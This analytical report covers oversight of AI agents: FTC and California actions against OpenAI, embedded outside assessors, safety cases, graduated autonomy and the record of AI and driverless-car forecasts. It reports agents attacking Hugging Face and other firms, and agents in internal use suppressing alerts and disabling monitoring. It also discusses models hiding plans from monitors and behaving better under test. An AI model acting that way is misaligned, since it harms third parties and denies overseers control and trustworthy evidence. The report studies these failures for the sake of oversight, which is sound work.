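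When NIST, the US standards agency, consulted companies about agents, Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness. A standard that required a person to approve every action would therefore conflict with what these companies have learned from their own products.

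On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Common standards would make developers' claims easier to compare, but the companies would be writing the standards they have to follow.

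### False claims about AI, and about oversight

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents what its AI does. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose software wrote customer reviews, partly because the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. As a result, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency does less about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about their abilities.

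The resulting cases have mostly concerned products far simpler than an automated researcher. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service. Air AI settled charges mainly about promised earnings and refunds, but also about the performance of its services. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) reports an $18 million judgment, of which the operators would pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. Penalties of this size would hardly deter a large developer, though the bans and the publicity might.

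In a much larger case, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). The attorney general says the tests lacked "proper oversight" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

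No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

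The suit could be easier to prove than the investors' case against Tesla, because "constant oversight" is a claim about the present. A court can compare it with staff schedules, monitoring logs and when people noticed the agents' activity. But a court can check the claim only after the company has made it and, in this case, after another company was attacked.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Some outside checks now start earlier. In September 2026 Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with much of the access its employees have. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research organizations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

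- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months, or about 500 person-days. By comparison, three researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than their own.

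OpenAI still controls much of the assessors' access. It chooses which employees Apollo can speak to freely. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company also approves each member of the assessors' teams. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

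Access to Slack messages matters because an assessor who reads only selected documents can't easily tell what is missing. The assessor may learn more from an engineer's message complaining that a monitor keeps failing than from the monitor's official test results.

The publication terms are better than the access terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. If OpenAI won't confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can report the refusal, but it can publish the statement only if it establishes the facts independently. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's first review altogether.

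### Safety cases before training continues

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning at the frontier, summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep them in isolated environments tested by having other AI agents try to break out, and store records where nobody can edit them. A live monitor should alert a person and automatically pause a training run before it does harm.

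A less obvious recommendation is that the software that grades a model's work shouldn't have access to the model's written reasoning. If it did, training might reward reasoning that looked harmless, and the model could learn to leave out its real plan. The monitor would then lose one of its best sources of evidence.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan. The September guidelines apply only to training, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. OpenAI staff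 carry out the review, and the company's safety advisers and a board committee may examine the decision.

An agent's safety case needs a narrower claim than "the model is safe". Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices with nobody approving each payment. The argument could have six steps:

1. Define the use. The agent may pay up to $5,000 to suppliers already on a list, can't change their bank details, and works under an accountant who reviews the payments every month.
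2. List the ways it could go wrong, such as paying twice, obeying instructions hidden in an invoice or getting around its own limits.
3. Set the highest acceptable rate of wrong payments before testing, say one in 10,000 invoices.
4. Gather evidence about the agent and about each safeguard separately.
5. Work out how often the agent and all the safeguards would fail together.
6. State which changes reopen the case, including a new model, a higher limit or an incident.

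*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four kinds of argument for ruling out a catastrophe, which can also help assess claims about AI agents. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent the harm, that the system could cause it but wouldn't, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge the system safe. For the invoice agent, limits enforced by the bank support the control argument and don't depend on the agent behaving well.

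The fifth step can mislead if it treats safeguards as independent. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong payment for 1% of invoices, a monitor misses 10% of those, and the bank's check misses 5%. If the two checks fail independently, wrong payments get through at a rate of

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00005

That is one in 20,000 invoices, which meets the target. But a well-forged invoice could easily get past both the bank and the monitor. If the monitor misses everything that the bank misses, the rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is five times the target.

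The evidence is weakest for the argument that an agent could do harm but wouldn't. Apollo will examine four claims of this kind: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that any attempt would show in their written reasoning. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it, so thousands of tests that find no subversion could be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues, citing research at Anthropic, note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision.

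Real use gives better evidence, but that evidence depends on how well the monitor works. If Apollo's researchers read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts at subversion, a million sessions could still contain up to 1,000 attempts, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. According to the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

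Evidence for containment has also needed repeated correction. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October with no internet access and additional safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). It is good that outsiders checked, but their findings show how easily a safety case can miss a flaw in containment.

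### Letting an agent earn more freedom

The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026 with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends what it calls graduated autonomy. Under this approach, more of an agent's actions need human approval at first, and fewer do as the agent proves reliable. People keep tighter control over actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues want developers to use performance data to decide when to give agents more freedom, rather than giving it by default.

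The recommendation fits what experienced users already do, but adds a condition that many of them skip. Because nobody can approve every step of a long task, it also allows people to review work in batches, watch without approving, or use other AI systems to help with oversight.

It doesn't define how much reliability is enough. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also proposes moving agents through stages based on demonstrated reliability. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent, but doesn't set a threshold or test whether the stages work.

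Under the rule of three, a company that wanted to relax approval for a type of action once fewer than one in 10,000 causes harm would need 30,000 harmless actions in a row. Agents that take 1,000 such actions a day would reach that number in a month. For a limit of one in a million, they would need over eight years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. With a new model every 11 weeks, no version would complete more than 77,000 actions, so even a perfect record couldn't show a harm rate below about one in 26,000.

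The company would also need to audit the results instead of counting approvals, because most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Each dangerous action that a person refused should count as a failure.

### Approving systems that change every few weeks

Even a good safety case leaves open whether someone outside the company should have to accept it before release. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national safety requirements, in Lehane's (2026) post *The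 AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

As with driverless cars, the best argument for requiring approval in advance is that agents can harm people who never chose to use them. Compensation awarded by a court can't make stolen data secret again. People harmed by an agent may not find out for a long time, either. OpenAI informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them.

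Opponents can answer that a general-purpose model lacks an aircraft's known purpose and fairly stable design. An examiner can't test every job customers might give it, and some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured, so an approval based on those tests would have given false assurance. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had learned, and then restored limited access.

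Time is a bigger problem. Apollo's pilot assessment will take four months, longer than the 11 weeks between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If every version needed a review that long before release, assessors would fall further behind with each one. Customers would also have to keep using an older model while a safer one was under review.

OpenAI already requires a safety review at each stage, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra without stopping the whole program. This weakens the claim that review before release is unworkable. The harder problem is giving outside reviewers enough access and staff to do the same work quickly.

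A regulator could reduce that burden by approving an agent's permissions and safeguards instead of every version of the model. The developer of the invoice agent could then install routine updates after repeating an agreed set of tests, but would need new approval before raising the payment limit or letting the agent add suppliers. California regulates driverless cars in a similar way. The weakness of both approaches is that an update can change a system's behavior without changing its permissions. For irreversible actions, a regulator could require human approval after each update until the new version has its own track record.

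## How past forecasts of automation turned out, and how to correct a new one

Safety cases and audits apply to systems that already exist. Before a system exists, anyone planning around a developer's forecast date has to judge it largely by how similar forecasts turned out. Researchers have collected and graded several sets of these forecasts, covering human-level AI, driverless cars and scores on AI tests.

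### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year for each prediction. Of the 62 predictions they labeled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread of predicted waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else.

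That comparison contained a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

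So even after the correction, people still tended to name a date about 20 years away, at least among AGI researchers. If each generation predicts a 20-year wait, the predicted date moves back a year for every year that passes, which is a slip rate of 1. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, offers some support for this, since people predicted similar waits before and after 2000. But this is a weak test because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another.

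People who publish predictions are also an unrepresentative group. AI Impacts found that survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements. The same bias may make early AI researchers seem more optimistic than they were. Six public predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, an early survey of 63 researchers was not much more optimistic than modern surveys.

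### Eighteen missed dates for driverless cars

Forecasts of driverless cars are easier to grade because most have come due. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces 20 forecasts that car and technology executives made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, some by the end of 2018. None came true on time, and by Brooks's count none has come true since.

The 18 forecasts were not independent, because the executives were forecasting the same technology at about the same time and could read each other's announcements, so their errors are closer to one shared mistake than to 18 separate ones. If the forecasts had been independent, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 15% of such forecasts come true. The list also consists of public claims, so it probably contains more bold forecasts than a survey of the same companies' engineers would have.

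In January 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like this eight years early, but he doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because people still advise the cars remotely and he doesn't call such a service driverless. This report's definition of unsupervised operation allows remote assistance, so by that definition he was much too pessimistic.

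In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks relaxed the definition for another forecast, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He marked it correct 18 months early. It is probably correct, since Waymo had reached only 14 cities by September, but a forecaster shouldn't score a forecast before its date. "No earlier than" forecasts also favor a skeptic, because they count as correct even if the event never happens.

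Even so, Brooks was too optimistic about several kinds of deployment. He thought electric cars might make up 30% of US car sales as early as 2027, but in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, a prediction he now considers in grave danger of failing.

### Test scores that rose faster than experts expected

Panels of experts have made the opposite mistake with AI test scores, underestimating them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, recruited 169 people for a tournament. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI models scored much higher than participants expected on three tests, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading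 comprehension.

A later panel made the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, more than four years early.

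Forecasters who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades forecasts from a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
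| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The high one may have missed more because of flaws in the benchmark than because of AI's limitations. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every problem properly might therefore have scored only about 84%.

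*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, overestimated progress on the same test. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same forecasters at AI Futures Project, estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, but AI sped up AI research less than predicted.

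The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The research figure fell partly because AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025, after METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The grading covers only 2025, so it excludes the large gains in time horizons in spring 2026.

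### Is capability too slow and deployment too fast?

These results suggest that people underestimate how fast test scores will rise and overestimate how soon systems will work without people. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast contains an example of each error. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and he expected a rise in AI propaganda that largely didn't happen.

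But most of the slow forecasts came from panels that researchers had invited, and most of the fast ones from executives speaking in public, so the kind of forecaster may explain as much as the kind of event. Individuals speaking in public have also been too fast about capability. *2025 in AI predictions* records one person who gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but no OpenAI model did.

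A fair test would have the same people forecast both AI capabilities and their real-world effects. The AI Digest survey comes closest, and its respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. That contradicts the rule that real-world effects always come later than forecast. But revenue can grow quickly while people supervise every task, so it doesn't test forecasts of unsupervised operation. Skeptics can also predict practical use too late. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly, then reversed his view within two months.

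Broad expert panels therefore do underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise, but forecasters in general do not. There is better evidence that forecasts of deployment without people are too early. Even Brooks, a skeptic, named some dates that were too early, though his San Francisco forecast is the clearest exception to this pattern.

### What lies between a good score and an empty driver's seat

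A test score is an average, so it rises when developers fix common failures, but a system running without human oversight must also handle rare problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but the requests piled up, cars waited in the road and Waymo suspended its service.

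Staffing for a power cut is difficult. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour, which keeps about 17 assistants busy. If a power cut makes each car need a minute of help 12 times an hour, the company needs 200 assistants at once. It can pay people to wait for a rare emergency, accept blocked streets or let the cars decide more by themselves. Waymo chose to give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

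Cost can delay deployment even when a system is safe enough. Besides its remote assistants, Waymo needs people to answer passengers, clean and charge the cars, and deal with minor problems on the street. Brooks reports that gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. A taxi driver does most of this without extra pay. Brooks therefore expects that how often people must intervene will determine whether driverless taxis make money.

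Liability and approval add delays, as happened with Level 3 cars and the payment rules for radiology. A forecaster who considers each condition separately can easily be too optimistic about all of them together. If reliability, liability, approval and cost each have an 80% chance of being settled by a given date, and they are independent, the chance that all four are settled is 0.8^4, or about 41%.

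### What developers know and what they gain

Developers see models months before the public does, and they also know about failed experiments, safety problems and plans for computing power. This should help them most with forecasts a few months ahead, and less with forecasts two years ahead, which depend on systems that nobody has built yet.

Developers also benefit when others believe an early forecast. Investors may pay more for shares, researchers may prefer to join the company that seems closest to a breakthrough, and customers may buy early. Brooks argues that many Tesla buyers paid for the driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis soon. A late forecast has fewer obvious benefits, although it may help a company seem cautious to regulators.

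A forecast can be too early even when the forecaster is honest. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts in AI, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Armstrong and Sotala cite research finding that managers estimate the length of projects quite well as long as they aren't directly involved in them. Companies don't always follow their apparent interests, though. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey made forecasts for Cybench that were too low, partly because they expected developers to avoid reporting high scores for fear of alarming regulators. Several heads of humanoid robot companies have publicly called their own industry overhyped.

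Studies comparing insiders with outsiders show large disagreements but don't establish who is more accurate. In AI Impacts' data, the median AGI researcher since 2000 expected human-level AI in 2033, 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel's dates were still late in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), in which the median expert expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century.

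*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over 38 questions, although superforecasters underestimated AI progress more. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later. These studies did not compare how accurately a company's staff and outsiders answered the same questions about the company's own products. Until a study does, outsiders should neither dismiss a developer's date nor accept it because the developer has better information.

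### Correcting a new forecast

The record suggests a procedure that anyone can apply to a new date.

1. Restate the claim with a task, an operating domain, the people who remain, an error rate with a baseline, and a date.
2. Choose at least two reference classes, which are sets of earlier, similar forecasts whose outcomes are known.
3. Adjust the date by the delays in each class.
4. Assign a probability to the restated claim.
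5. Name early signs, and decide in advance how much each would change the probability.
6. Score the probability when the date arrives.

Restating the claim can be difficult. AI Futures Project used as a milestone the point at which a company would rather lay off its software engineers than give up AI. A reader objected that no company faces this choice and that people could disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. AI Futures Project accepted the criticism but considered the alternatives worse. A forecast of what an agent will do in a specified test leaves less room for disagreement.

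The choice of reference class can determine the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala point out that a forecaster could group AI with computer chips, which improved exponentially for decades, and expect rapid progress, or group it with earlier predictions of human-level AI and expect another delay. Even a class that looks suitable can mislead. According to a review quoted by a commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed in a well-known forecast that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, based on progress at an easy image-recognition task, but the rate on harder problems at the frontier was about 200%. Using several classes shows how much the forecast depends on the choice, though it doesn't prevent such errors.

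The adjusted wait is the forecast's remaining wait divided by 1 − s, where s is the slip rate. Progress at 65% of the expected pace, as measured for *AI 2027*, is equivalent to a slip rate of 0.35, so a forecast wait of 13 months becomes 20.

For the probability, a simple starting point is the rule of succession. If k of the n forecasts in a class came true, the estimated chance for the next one is

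(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a short record from giving a probability of 0% or 100%. For the 18 executives' forecasts that had come due, the rule gives 1/20, or 5%. A forecaster should then adjust that figure for any differences between the new case and the past ones.

The Brier score measures how good the probabilities were. For each forecast, take the difference between the probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the differences and average them over all N forecasts:

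B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity during 2025, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three happened, so the score was

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, even though two of the three forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The 30% forecast accounts for most of the error, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's skill, which is another reason for developers to make many small, checkable forecasts instead of one big one.

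### The March 2028 date under two reference classes

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 but has not specified a test, so the target needs restating. A checkable version is that, by 31 March 2028, an OpenAI system will write 20 papers on machine-learning questions that outsiders choose. People may set the budget and stop the system, but may not help with the research. Reviewers must accept the system's papers at least as often as human papers on the same questions, without knowing which papers came from AI.

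The two reference classes are OpenAI's research intern, which the company declared finished on time, and Tesla's forecasts of unsupervised driving. Of the 11 Tesla promises in the earlier table that had come due or been rescheduled by late November 2026, only the Austin service opened on time, and it had an employee in the car. In early December 2026, OpenAI's current forecast was for a date 16 months away.

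| Reference class | Slip rate | Corrected date | Chance of being on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | 0 | March 2028 | 2/3, or 67% |
| Tesla, owners' cars, latest revision | 0.4 | February 2029 | 2/13, or 15% |
| Tesla, owners' cars since 2019 | 0.87 | March 2037 | 2/13, or 15% |

The corrected dates differ by up to nine years, and one probability is more than four times the other. The pace measured for *AI 2027* gives December 2028, which is between the earliest and latest corrected dates.

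OpenAI's intern forecast comes from the same company and field as the new one, but a single success is compatible with an underlying success rate from 16% to 99%, if every rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Tesla's record is longer but less similar, because Tesla was trying to remove the driver from cars on public roads, whereas OpenAI plans to keep people supervising a system that it can use inside the company. Liability, approval and the cost of remote helpers should therefore delay OpenAI less than Tesla.

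Averaging the two probabilities gives 41%, which seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that OpenAI will announce it has met its target. The probability for the restated claim should be lower, perhaps 20%, because it requires success on open-ended research, where the outside test of two projects found serious weaknesses, and because OpenAI can't satisfy it by choosing an easier definition. The probability that the system could do this work without any supervisors should be lower still.

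OpenAI's success rate on long tasks can serve as an early sign. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that agents will complete 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October 2027, and that this would raise their forecast from 20% to 40%. A lower success rate must then reduce the forecast to 10%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 20%. If neither result would change the forecast, the success rate isn't a useful sign.

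In April 2028 anyone can compute the forecasts' Brier scores, where lower is better. If the restated claim turns out false, the 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 67% forecast scores 0.45. If it turns out true, they score 0.64 and 0.11, respectively.
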